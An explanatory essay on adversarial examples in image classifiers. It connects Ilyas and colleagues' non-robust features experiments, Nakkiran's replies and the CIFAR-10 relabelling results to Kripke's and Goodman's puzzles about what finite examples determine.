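# Non-robust features as evidence about which properties neural classifiers track

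## What a labelled training set leaves open

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. People collect pictures and label them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's labels agree with theirs, without anyone writing a rule for "bird". The trained network is usually accurate on new pictures of the same sort, but someone who knows the network can change a picture so slightly that people see no relevant difference, and the network will give it another label with high confidence.

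For some years most researchers blamed these failures on noise that the networks had picked up from their particular training pictures. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued from experiments that some of the small changes instead alter non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the right label in ordinary pictures but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connected this finding with an old philosophical puzzle about whether a finite set of examples can single out one property from all the others that fit. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network trained on the label "bird" may respond partly to a property other than being a bird, and its training pictures fit both properties.

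### Classifiers, test sets and small changes

Training uses a loss function, which measures how far the network's output on a labelled picture is from the label. The gradient of the loss is its rate of change with respect to each parameter, and it gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters to reduce the loss. The training program makes a small adjustment in that direction, then repeats the process with other pictures many thousands of times.

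CIFAR-10 is a standard collection for this work, drawn by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton from a larger stock of tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has three colour values, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. The training set, used to adjust the parameters, has 50,000 pictures. Researchers hold back the other 10,000, the test set, to measure accuracy. Both sets come from the same source, so they very probably share any quirk that is common throughout one of them.

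An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a classifier changes its label while people see no relevant difference. The alteration is called the perturbation. The limit may cap the change to any single number in the picture. For instance, a cap of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 lets all 3,072 numbers change by up to 8 each. The limit may instead cap the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, which is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.

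Finding a perturbation takes the same calculus as training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that an attacker holds the parameters fixed and takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change the image so that the loss rises. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, reduces the total change if it exceeds the allowed limit, and repeats. To produce a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. In the best-known example, which Buckner reproduces, a classifier labelled a perturbed photograph of a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

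The drop in accuracy depends more on the direction of a perturbation than on its size. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, a set of slides on the first paper about adversarial examples, reports a comparison on handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.063, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, though more than 50% larger, left accuracy at 51%.

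A computer can search for changes to a picture that raise the loss, but it has no independent way to check that the altered picture still shows a panda. The limit on the size of the change substitutes for that human judgement. The definition of an adversarial example therefore already refers to the intended property, which is what the labellers meant the label to stand for.

### Quus and grue

There are about 10^7398 possible images in CIFAR-10's format, and the training set labels 50,000 of them. Many different rules fit all 50,000 labels but classify other images differently.

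Saul Kripke made a problem of this kind famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an example from arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Define a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Someone now asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which 125 might be correct. It is correct arithmetically, which the sceptic grants. But it correctly answers a question containing the word "plus" only if "plus" meant addition, and the sceptic asks what fact about you made it mean that. Perfect memory of your past sums would not help, because they all fit both functions. A memorised general instruction would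 not help either, because the sceptic can raise the same doubt about its words.

Nelson Goodman posed a related riddle in the 1950s. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Why do those emeralds support the prediction that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and not the prediction that they will be grue? *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recounts Goodman's argument that the date in its definition doesn't make "grue" contrived. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so what counts as simple depends on the language one starts from.

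Goodman asked which predictions past cases support, and Kripke asked what past use of a word meant. A labelled training set raises both problems, since its makers want the network to label new cases correctly, and "correctly" has to mean something. Quus and grue are each a deviant rule that agrees with the intended rule on all the examples given and departs from it elsewhere. The slides on adversarial examples include, under the heading of apocrypha, a network that was supposed to tell tanks from trucks in aerial photographs but had actually learned to detect parking lots. Whether or not the story is true, it differs from Kripke's in that nobody had to invent the parking-lot rule. Parking lots matched the labels in the photographs, so a network following that rule would have scored perfectly on a test set taken from the same photographs.

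Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, make this point about the testing of language models. They argue that accuracy on held-out cases adds only finitely many more examples and cannot by itself establish which rule a model has acquired. In their addition tests, models that scored almost perfectly on numbers of familiar length collapsed on longer ones. The collapse shows that those models were not computing addition over the whole range, but it does not show what they were computing instead.

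### Three senses of "natural"

One well-known answer to the sceptic is David Lewis's naturalness reply. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that when past use leaves several candidates for what a word means, it means the most natural one. Adding is going on in the same way, while quadding "is worse by a disjunction" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality*, 2022). Green is likewise more natural than grue, although Kripke had already rejected a similar appeal to simplicity. Applied to CIFAR-10, the reply would be that "bird" stands for birds because being a bird is more natural than belonging to some gerrymandered set of pixel arrays that includes all the collection's bird images.

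How good that reply is depends on what "natural" means, and writers use the word in at least three senses. For Lewis, a natural property marks a real division in the world that would exist whether or not anyone noticed it. His examples include unit charge and sphericality. W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has shaped human senses so that we notice some similarities more readily than others. In this second sense, a property is natural if it is salient to creatures like us. Properties that are natural in one of these senses are often natural in the other, but not always, since fool's gold looks like gold but is chemically different.

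In the remaining sense, a property is natural for a given machine if that machine learns it easily. *Complexity and intelligence* states that no machine can learn an arbitrary rule and that a machine's architecture determines which rules it learns easily. He and Wu (2026), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, turn this into a theorem, starting from the task of reversing a string of symbols. One learner stores each symbol under its position. If its training strings stop at 40 symbols, its training is compatible with any behaviour at position 41. Another learner moves a counter up as it reads the string and down as it produces the output. It never uses the counter's value, only the symbol it read when the counter was last at its current position. This learner can face only eight different situations, all of which it has encountered by the time it has seen strings of length two.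 He and Wu prove that for any learner of the positional kind, there is another that behaves identically on the training inputs but differently on some longer input. If learners detect only whether things are the same, and have a limited number of internal states and records, enough correct examples do determine the rule for every input their memory can hold.

The theorem answers part of the sceptic's challenge by showing how a learner's design can settle what examples leave open. It is of limited help with photographs, because the proof requires the learner to have met, during training, everything its decisions can depend on, and a classifier that reads 3,072 pixel values falls far short of that. The theorem also covers only the rule the learner acquires, which may differ from the rule the teacher means. If the teacher means quus, and its threshold is above every number in the lessons, the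 same learner will go on adding past the threshold and be wrong by the teacher's standard.

### What the examples fix and what the network responds to

The case of the quus teacher raises two questions that discussions of adversarial examples often conflate. The first is what meaning the labellers' finite examples fix for the label, and the second is what the trained network responds to.

The labellers had more to go on than pictures. On his CIFAR-10 page, Krizhevsky explains that "truck" covers only big trucks, that "automobile" covers sedans, SUVs and similar vehicles, and that neither class includes pickup trucks. Because pickups are left out, the pictures fit a rule that counts them as trucks just as well as one that counts them as automobiles. Human readers can settle the question from Krizhevsky's description, although Kripke's sceptic would still ask what they mean by "big trucks".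 The network is trained on the labelled pictures without that description.

If that network is shown a pickup, it will still return one of its ten labels. In this respect it differs from Kripke's speaker. Philosophers who try to ground meaning in what a speaker is disposed to say run into what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the finitude problem. Most numbers are too large for anyone to add, so there is no fact about what the speaker would answer, and quus can always diverge from plus for those numbers. The classifier has a fixed picture size, so its parameters determine an output for every one of the 10^7398 possible inputs, including those that nobody will ever make.

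So the sceptic cannot claim that the network's outputs are indeterminate, but how to describe them remains open. One can always say that a network tracks membership in the set of pictures it labels "bird", which *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes as potentially a "squiggly alien set" full of obvious non-birds. That description fits every output without explaining why the network produced it. A more useful description would identify the property of the pictures that accounts for the outputs, so that someone who knew it could predict how the label would change when the picture did.

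Calling an output an error requires a standard that the outputs themselves don't supply. The encyclopedia describes a speaker, Smith, who always forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If "+" means whatever function Smith is disposed to compute, she has correctly computed a function other than addition. Similarly, if "gibbon" means whatever the network gives that label, the altered panda is a gibbon and the 99.3% confidence was justified.

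Judged by what the labellers intended, the network's answer to an adversarial picture is wrong. But that standard comes from outside the network, and the answer counts as wrong whether the network has malfunctioned or has responded reliably to something its trainers did not have in mind. Another possible standard, based on how the network was trained, is low loss on pictures from the original source, but adversarial pictures do not come from that source. According to the slides on the first paper, the network "is doing exactly what it's designed to do".

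### Correlation, reliance and selection

"Tracking" a property can mean that the network's outputs correlate with it, that they depend on it causally, or that training selected the network for responding to it. Much of the disagreement over non-robust features comes from people treating evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

An internal state can correlate with many features of the world at once. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) say in *Use and usability* that a state carries information about a feature when it depends on that feature statistically. If a network's "bird" output carries information about birds, it also carries information about whatever tends to accompany birds in photographs, such as open sky and thin branches. Correlation also doesn't determine what counts as an error. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area that responds to human faces and to electrical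 outlets that look like faces. Judged by correlation alone, the area is a good detector of things that are either faces or outlets. Its response to an outlet counts as a mistake only if we suppose that the area serves some task, such as recognising other people.

Causal reliance is a stronger claim and needs a different kind of test. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a network's internal activity. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it to make decisions. It can, for example, be left over from earlier processing. To establish reliance, researchers have to intervene by changing only that property and observing the output. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives interventions the role of checking what probes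 suggest. Probes can also fail in the same way as classifiers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes meant to detect whether a language model's internal state encoded a true statement. They did well on their training statements but badly on negated ones, apparently because they had found something that merely correlated with truth in the training sets.

If reliance alone set the standard, Smith's carry-free sums would still count as correct. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a system can exploit information without being capable of error, and that philosophers appeal to history partly to explain how error is possible. For example, neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and a neuron that fires when no edge is present therefore misrepresents.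 *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar view of artificial networks, counting an outcome as a success if earlier outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour that led to it.

A classifier has a selection history, since each training step reinforced whatever lowered the loss, but it is much less clear whether that history picks out one property. Philosophers of biology have long argued about a similar case, a frog that snaps at any small dark moving thing. Its ancestors survived because most of those things were flies, which are nourishing in a way that dark specks as such are not. That is some reason to say that selection was for catching flies. In training, a classifier is rewarded only for agreeing with the label. A pixel pattern that predicts "bird" improves that agreement whether or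 not a person can see it, so one could say that training selected for detecting the pattern. One could also reply that people assigned the labels because they saw birds, so training selected for detecting birds, much as selection in the frog was for catching flies. The training record is compatible with both descriptions, so an appeal to selection needs support from experiments on what the network does when the bird appears without the pattern or the pattern without the bird.

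### What would count as evidence

An adversarial example shows that a network's output depends on something besides what people see. On its own, it is weak evidence that the network tracks some other property, because the cause could be a bug, a weakness of one trained network that reflects no predictive pattern in the data. A bug confined to one network is less likely if the perturbation transfers, meaning that it also fools a network trained separately. Buckner notes that transferred examples even tend to get the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that different hastily written programs are unlikely to share a bug. A reader of the essay replied that people solving the same programming puzzle often do write the same bug, and networks with similar designs and training data might well share a weakness too.

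A convincing finding would need to identify the rival property without reference to the outputs it is meant to explain. It would need to show that when the property is changed and the subject of the picture stays the same, the network's label follows the property. The property would also have to predict the right label in unaltered pictures that were not used to construct it, since otherwise it could not explain why the network does well on ordinary photographs. Supporting the claim about selection would also require showing that training can pick up the property. The most direct test is to train a new network on pictures whose labels can be predicted from the rival property but not from the visible subject, and then test it on ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels.

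## The relabelling experiment

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built training sets in which the visible subject of each picture was either unrelated to its label or consistently paired with a wrong one. A perturbation too small for people to notice predicted the label instead. Networks trained on these sets classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The claim that adversarial perturbations alter predictive patterns in the data comes from this experiment.

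Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries*, had already found patterns that push a CIFAR-10 network towards one class almost regardless of the picture. For example, when they added mild diamond-shaped striping to a picture of a deer, the network labelled it "frog". The network also used such patterns to classify unaltered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues added a test of whether such patterns carry enough information to teach a new network the classes.

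### Useful features and robust features

The definitions cover the simplest case, with two classes and a label y that is either +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that maps a picture x to a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks or the whole output of a trained network. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature to have mean 0 and mean square 1 over the data, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look more predictive.

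A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, which means that for some positive number ρ,

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data distribution. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign.

A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label under attack. For some positive number γ,

E[inf over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

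δ is any allowed perturbation, and "inf" is the lowest value that δ can produce for a given picture. The formula averages these worst cases across pictures.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, so its average under attack is negative. It tends to indicate the right label in unaltered images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong one.

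In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and outputs the sign of the total. Standard training rewards a feature only for its correlation with the label, regardless of whether a small change to the picture could reverse that correlation. Robust training computes the loss on the worst allowed perturbation of each picture, so it penalises a classifier for using features that an attacker can reverse. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) extends the definitions to many classes by letting a feature return one number per class and averaging the number for the correct class.

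The definitions cover more than Ilyas and colleagues intended. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, pointed out that one could combine a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The combination counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data. Such a counterpart could match the robust feature on every picture that ever occurs and reverse it on nearby arrays of pixels that never do, much as quus matches addition for small numbers and differs from it for larger ones.

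The formal definition guarantees that non-robust features exist, whatever photographs are like. Ilyas, posting as andrew_ilyas in an online discussion of the paper, accepted a similar point from a reader and replied that "the existence of a feature is different from a network actually using it". The case that classifiers use these features therefore rests on the experiment.

### Building the two sets

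Ilyas and colleagues first used standard methods to train a ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, on CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they chose a target class, perturbed the picture towards that class in 100 small steps, and replaced the original label with the target class. They then trained another network from scratch on the altered pictures with their new labels and tested it on unaltered pictures with their ordinary labels.

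Each perturbation could move an image a straight-line distance of at most 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1. It could reach that limit by changing a single value by half its range, or by changing all 3,072 values by about 0.009 each, a little over two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An image of a dog altered this way still looks like a dog, so its new label looks plainly wrong.

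In one version of the set, the target class was random, so a picture's visible subject carries no information about its label. The pictures labelled "cat" include about as many dogs as ships or frogs, and roughly a tenth of them show cats by chance.

In the other version, the target was always the next class on the list. Every airplane was labelled "automobile", every cat "deer" and every dog "frog", while trucks, the last class, were labelled "airplane". The visible subject therefore predicted the training label perfectly, but a network that learned to use it would misclassify ordinary test images.

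The shifted labels are a stronger test than the random ones. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the same six authors (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues) explain why, using a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose a perturbation can move it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them. The attacker raises it slightly in pictures that will be labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in those that will be labelled "dog". This creates a faint correlation in the right direction, so a network could still learn about cats and dogs from a robust feature.

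If every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", the perturbation moves the feature from 1 to 0.9 in a cat. The feature still indicates a cat, so a network that relies on it will learn to call cats dogs. The perturbation can weaken that false association but is too small to reverse it.

### How well the new networks did

Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on restricted ImageNet, a subset of a large photograph collection that they grouped into nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The table gives each network's accuracy on unaltered test pictures with ordinary labels.

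| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10%, and a network that had learned perfectly to predict the shifted labels from what the pictures visibly show would score zero. The 43.7% result is far above both baselines, though it is less than half of normal accuracy. The restricted ImageNet scores are harder to compare with guessing, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that went into the set are dogs. If the test pictures keep ImageNet's proportions, answering "dog" every time would score about 58%. Training on the relabelled sets would not have encouraged a network to do this, though, because random labels cover the classes evenly and shifting gives the dog pictures another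 label.

In the online discussion, one reader suspected that the patterns existed only in the original training and test pictures. Ilyas responded by testing the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers had collected independently. The network trained on random labels scored 55% there, and the one trained on shifted labels scored 44%. Ilyas added that the paper's claims cover only pictures from the same distribution, and that he couldn't say whether the features carry over to other datasets.

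A second check used a robustly trained network to compute the perturbations. Changes of this size mostly fail to alter such a network's label, so they should contain little information about the target class. A new network trained on the resulting shifted set gave the true label for 5.8% of ordinary test pictures and the next label on the list for 65.5%. It had learned to match the visible subjects to their shifted labels, such as "frog" for dogs. When the perturbations came from the standard network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%. Networks therefore have no general tendency to recover the true labels from mislabelled training data, and the difference must come from the perturbations. With random labels, the network in the same check still gave the true label for 25.2% of test pictures, well above guessing, which fits the concern that random targets let some robust information through.

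Other researchers have replicated the basic result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, independently reimplemented the experiment and reproduced the result. Seven years later, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

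The balance between the two kinds of feature is less stable. Nakkiran's network, trained on shifted labels, gave the true label for 33.2% of test pictures and the shifted label for 27.3%. When he capped the change to each colour value instead of the total distance, the true label fell to 23.7% and the shifted label rose to 40.4%. So in that version, the visible subject had more influence than the perturbation.

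*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) repeats the experiment with perturbations that each work on many images, and finds that they contain some useful signal, but less than ordinary perturbations do. According to *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), the second network's accuracy also depends on how long the first one had trained. A relabelled set therefore carries the features that one network responded to at one point in its training, which may be a small sample of those in the images.

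### Learning a right rule from wrong labels

An artificial case with two measurements shows how training on wrong labels can produce right answers. It belongs to the setting that Ilyas and colleagues analyse mathematically, in which each class's measurements follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first measurement, x1, has mean y and standard deviation 1. The second, x2, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05, and is independent of x1 within each class. x1 can represent what people see, and x2 a faint pattern they miss. The class means of x2 differ by only 0.2, but x2 varies so little within each class that it predicts the label better than x1 does. Used alone, x1 gives the right label 84% of the time and x2 98%.

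The best classifier weights each measurement by the size of its mean divided by its variance. That gives 1/1² = 1 for x1 and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for x2, so the classifier outputs the sign of

x1 + 40·x2

When y is +1, this sum has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and standard deviation √(1 + 4), or about 2.24. It is positive 98.7% of the time, and by symmetry the classifier does equally well when y is −1.

Now an attacker shifts x2 by 0.2 against the label, so that its mean goes from 0.1y to −0.1y. When y is +1, the sum has mean 1 − 4 = −3, and accuracy falls to 9%. The same shift applied to x1 would have left accuracy above 98%. Under the formal definitions, after rescaling, the shift changes the usefulness of x2 from 0.89 to −0.89, but reduces that of x1 only from 0.71 to 0.57. So x1 is a robust feature and x2 is a useful, non-robust one.

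Next, give every shifted point the opposite label, t = −y, and train a new classifier. The mean of x1 is still y, which is −t, so x1 now points away from the label. The mean of x2 is −0.1y, which is 0.1t, so x2 is related to the new label exactly as it was to the old one. The best rule for the relabelled points is

−x1 + 40·x2

On the original data, when y is +1, this sum has mean −1 + 4 = 3 and the same standard deviation as before, so the rule is right 91% of the time, even though every label in its training set was wrong. The rule uses x1 with the wrong sign, but x2 outweighs it.

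The experiment would give a different result if the classifier's vulnerability were a bug. Suppose x2 has mean 0 in both classes, so it predicts nothing, but a badly trained classifier still uses x1 + 40·x2. Shifting x2 by 0.2 against the label fools this classifier almost every time. After relabelling, x2 has mean 0.2t only because the attacker shifted it, and the best rule for the relabelled points is −x1 + 80·x2. On the original data, x2 is noise again and the rule gives x1 the wrong sign, so it is right about 40% of the time, worse than chance.

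The faulty classifier's sum is also an example of Goh's mixture, since it combines a useful, robust measurement with a useless, fragile one and passes the formal test for a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues replied to Goh that if all the features in CIFAR-10 were such mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped only the useless part, and the network trained on shifted labels would have failed on ordinary pictures. Goh agreed that the experiment separates these mixtures from features that are themselves both useful and fragile, and found this surprising because the definition doesn't separate them.

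However, Gaussian examples can mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) proves that a classifier for two Gaussian classes can reach perfect test accuracy even if an attacker has perturbed its training data so strongly that nearly all of it is effectively mislabelled. This does not hold for CIFAR-10. The two-measurement case explains how relabelling can work, but the evidence that it works on photographs comes from the trained networks.

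### The link with transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that many adversarial examples made for one network also fool networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different pictures from the same source. Non-robust features would explain this. If the features are in the data, separately trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a feature for one network will reverse it for another.

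Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of this explanation. They took the shifted set made with ResNet-50 and trained networks of five designs on it: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. A design that learns well from this set presumably picks up the features that ResNet-50 uses, so attacks made for ResNet-50 should easily fool normally trained networks of that design. As predicted, the designs with higher accuracy on ordinary test pictures also had higher transfer success. Accuracy ranged from roughly 25% to 50% across the designs, and transfer success ranged from roughly 60% to 100%.

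Five network designs are a small sample, and they may share bugs as well as features. A shared bug could explain why attacks transfer, but not why a network trained on the attacks does well on ordinary photographs, so the correlation is better evidence for shared features than transfer alone. Nakkiran added another data point by constructing perturbations that hardly transfer. New networks trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes.

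### What the authors claimed

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are sensitive to features that generalise well. They argued that, for a classifier, ears or a tail are "no more natural" than any other equally predictive feature. They described adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, because people decide that two pictures within a certain distance of each other should get the same label.

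The remark about ears is correct about the loss in their framework, which rewards equally correlated features equally. But one of two equally predictive features may still be much easier for a network to learn. The authors allowed for this in their later responses, where they listed two claims they had not meant to make.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" allows in a footnote that some adversarial examples may be bugs. A network that overfits a finite training set, for instance, can have weaknesses unrelated to any useful feature. Engstrom and colleagues explained that fixing every bug would still leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features.

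The other was that the dataset is the only cause. Photographs may contain a predictive, fragile pattern that a given network never learns, and perhaps only certain architectures can learn the patterns behind adversarial examples. If so, how natural a feature is to a classifier depends on the classifier's design as well as on how well the feature predicts the label.

### What an ordinary network tracks

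The second network classified unaltered photographs successfully, although the visible content of its training images was uninformative or misleading about the labels. It must therefore have learned the classes from something in the perturbations, so some of the patterns they alter correlate with the right labels in unaltered photographs. The shifted set also shows that standard training can pick up such patterns even when a visible alternative fits every training label. The first network changes its output when a perturbation alters these patterns and leaves the subject unchanged, which is evidence that it relies on them. A network trained on the label "bird" therefore responds partly to patterns other than the bird that people see.

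The experiment does not show that the network responds only to non-robust features. The accuracies in the table are not shares of the network's normal performance. A robustly trained network, which makes much less use of non-robust features, scored 90.8% on CIFAR-10, and the network trained on random labels scored 63.3%. These figures add up to far more than 100% because for many pictures either kind of feature is enough to get the label right.

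Ilyas suggested in the online discussion that the network trained on shifted labels paid more attention to non-robust features, since it gave the true label more often than the shifted one. That comparison comes from pictures in which an attacker had strengthened the non-robust evidence for the training label, and in one of Nakkiran's versions the network gave the shifted label more often. Ilyas also wrote in the discussion that he could not say conclusively which kind of feature matters more. The results are compatible with a network that recognises birds mainly by shape and plumage and uses non-robust features to settle doubtful cases, and also with one that does the reverse.

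## Perturbations that carry no feature of the data

Ilyas and colleagues made their perturbations by following the gradient of the attacked network's loss. Nakkiran suspected that this gradient mixes features that predict the target class in ordinary photographs with weaknesses of that one network that have nothing to do with the class. For example, turning a dog into an "airplane" probably involves making the picture bluer, and blueness does predict "airplane" because airplanes usually appear against a blue sky. In 2019 he found a way to make perturbations that almost entirely exploit the network's weaknesses.

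### Fooling one network but not ten others

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to serve as the target of the attack. He then trained ten more networks of the same design, each starting from different random parameters. An ordinary attack lowers only the attacked network's loss for the target label. His attack lowers the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

f is the attacked network, the f_i are the other ten, x is the picture, t is the target label and y is the true label. The first term falls as f's prediction moves towards t. The second stays low only if the other ten networks keep predicting y. At each step the attacker follows the gradient of the sum.

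The extra condition barely lowered the attack's success rate. With a limit on straight-line distance, the attack made f give the target label for 99.3% of pictures, compared with 99.9% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then tested the perturbed pictures on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used to make them. Ordinary perturbations produced the target label 82.5% of the time, while those made under the extra condition produced it 1.7% of the time.

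He also built shifted sets from both kinds of perturbation, trained new networks on them, and tested those networks on ordinary pictures. The last two columns show the share of test pictures to which the networks gave the true label and the share to which they gave the next label on the list.

| Limit applies to | Perturbation | Transfer | True label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance | Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
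| Total distance | Non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Each colour value | Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each colour value | Non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The networks trained on non-transferring perturbations learned from what the pictures visibly show, so they labelled most dogs "frog". The comparison is also a control for the original experiment. Nakkiran changed only the perturbations, and accuracy on the true labels fell from 33.2% to 2.8%. The earlier network must therefore have learned the true classes from the part of the perturbation that other networks respond to.

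The second term of the sum rewards higher confidence in the true label across the ten networks, so the perturbation may add faint evidence for the picture's original class. In a shifted set, a new network would learn to pair that evidence with the wrong label, which would lower its score on true labels. Crawford and colleagues reran the construction with random labels, so that evidence for the original class was unrelated to the training label. Their network scored 11.3% on ordinary pictures, barely above guessing, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations with random labels. The non-transferring perturbations therefore held almost no usable information about their target classes.

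### A third measurement

The earlier example with two measurements can show why retraining fails here. There x1, the visible measurement, has mean y and standard deviation 1, and x2, the faint pattern, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. Now add x3, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 in both classes, so that it predicts nothing. Suppose that by some accident of training the network gives x3 the same weight as x2 and outputs the sign of

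x1 + 40·x2 + 40·x3

When y is +1, this sum has mean 5 and standard deviation √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The network is right 95% of the time, compared with 98.7% if it had ignored x3. Ordinary testing would show only this slightly lower accuracy.

An attacker now shifts x3 alone by 0.2 against the label. The mean of the sum drops to 5 − 8 = −3, and the network is wrong 84% of the time. The attack does not transfer to a separately trained network that gives x3 no weight, because that network's answer would not change.

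Next, give every attacked point the opposite label, t = −y. Both x1 and x2 now point away from the label, with means −t and −0.1t. Only x3 points towards it, with mean 0.2t, because the attacker put it there. The best rule for the relabelled points is

−x1 − 40·x2 + 80·x3

On the original data, when y is +1, this sum has mean −1 − 4 + 0 = −5 and standard deviation √(1 + 4 + 16), or about 4.6. So the new network predicts the true label about 14% of the time and the flipped label the other 86%. Nakkiran's 2.8% and 70.8% follow the same pattern with ten classes.

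An ordinary attack limited to a total distance of 0.2 would shift both x2 and x3, each by about 0.14, because the network weights them equally. It would fool the network 98% of the time. After relabelling, x2 has mean 0.04t and x3 has mean 0.14t. The best rule is then roughly −x1 + 17·x2 + 57·x3, which is right on 58% of the original data. In the earlier example, attacking x2 alone led to a rule that was right 91% of the time. How well a classifier trained on relabelled data predicts the true classes can therefore depend on how much of the perturbation was in useless measurements.

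### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argued, nothing is both predictive and fragile. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either white, with every value at +1, or black, with every value at −1, before random noise moves each value by up to 0.1. 10% of the labels are wrong. The sign of the average value identifies the colour correctly even if an attacker moves every value by nearly 0.9.

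He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel value by 0.01, a tenth the size of the random noise, then flipped its answer for almost every test picture.

The network was robust after one pass through the training set, but lost that robustness as further training made it fit the wrong labels. A white picture labelled "black" differs from other white pictures only in its random pixel noise, so to fit that label the network has to change its answer over a very short distance. Nakkiran reports that the effect needs both wrong labels and pixel noise. If all the labels were correct, there would be nothing to memorise, and if there were no pixel noise, no function could fit both labels because the mislabelled white pictures would be identical to the correctly labelled ones.

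An attacker cannot turn a test picture into a mislabelled training picture with a change of 0.01, because two white pictures of this kind almost always differ by more than 0.18 in at least one of their 3,072 values. The network must therefore also give wrong answers on pictures quite different from the mislabelled examples that caused the errors.

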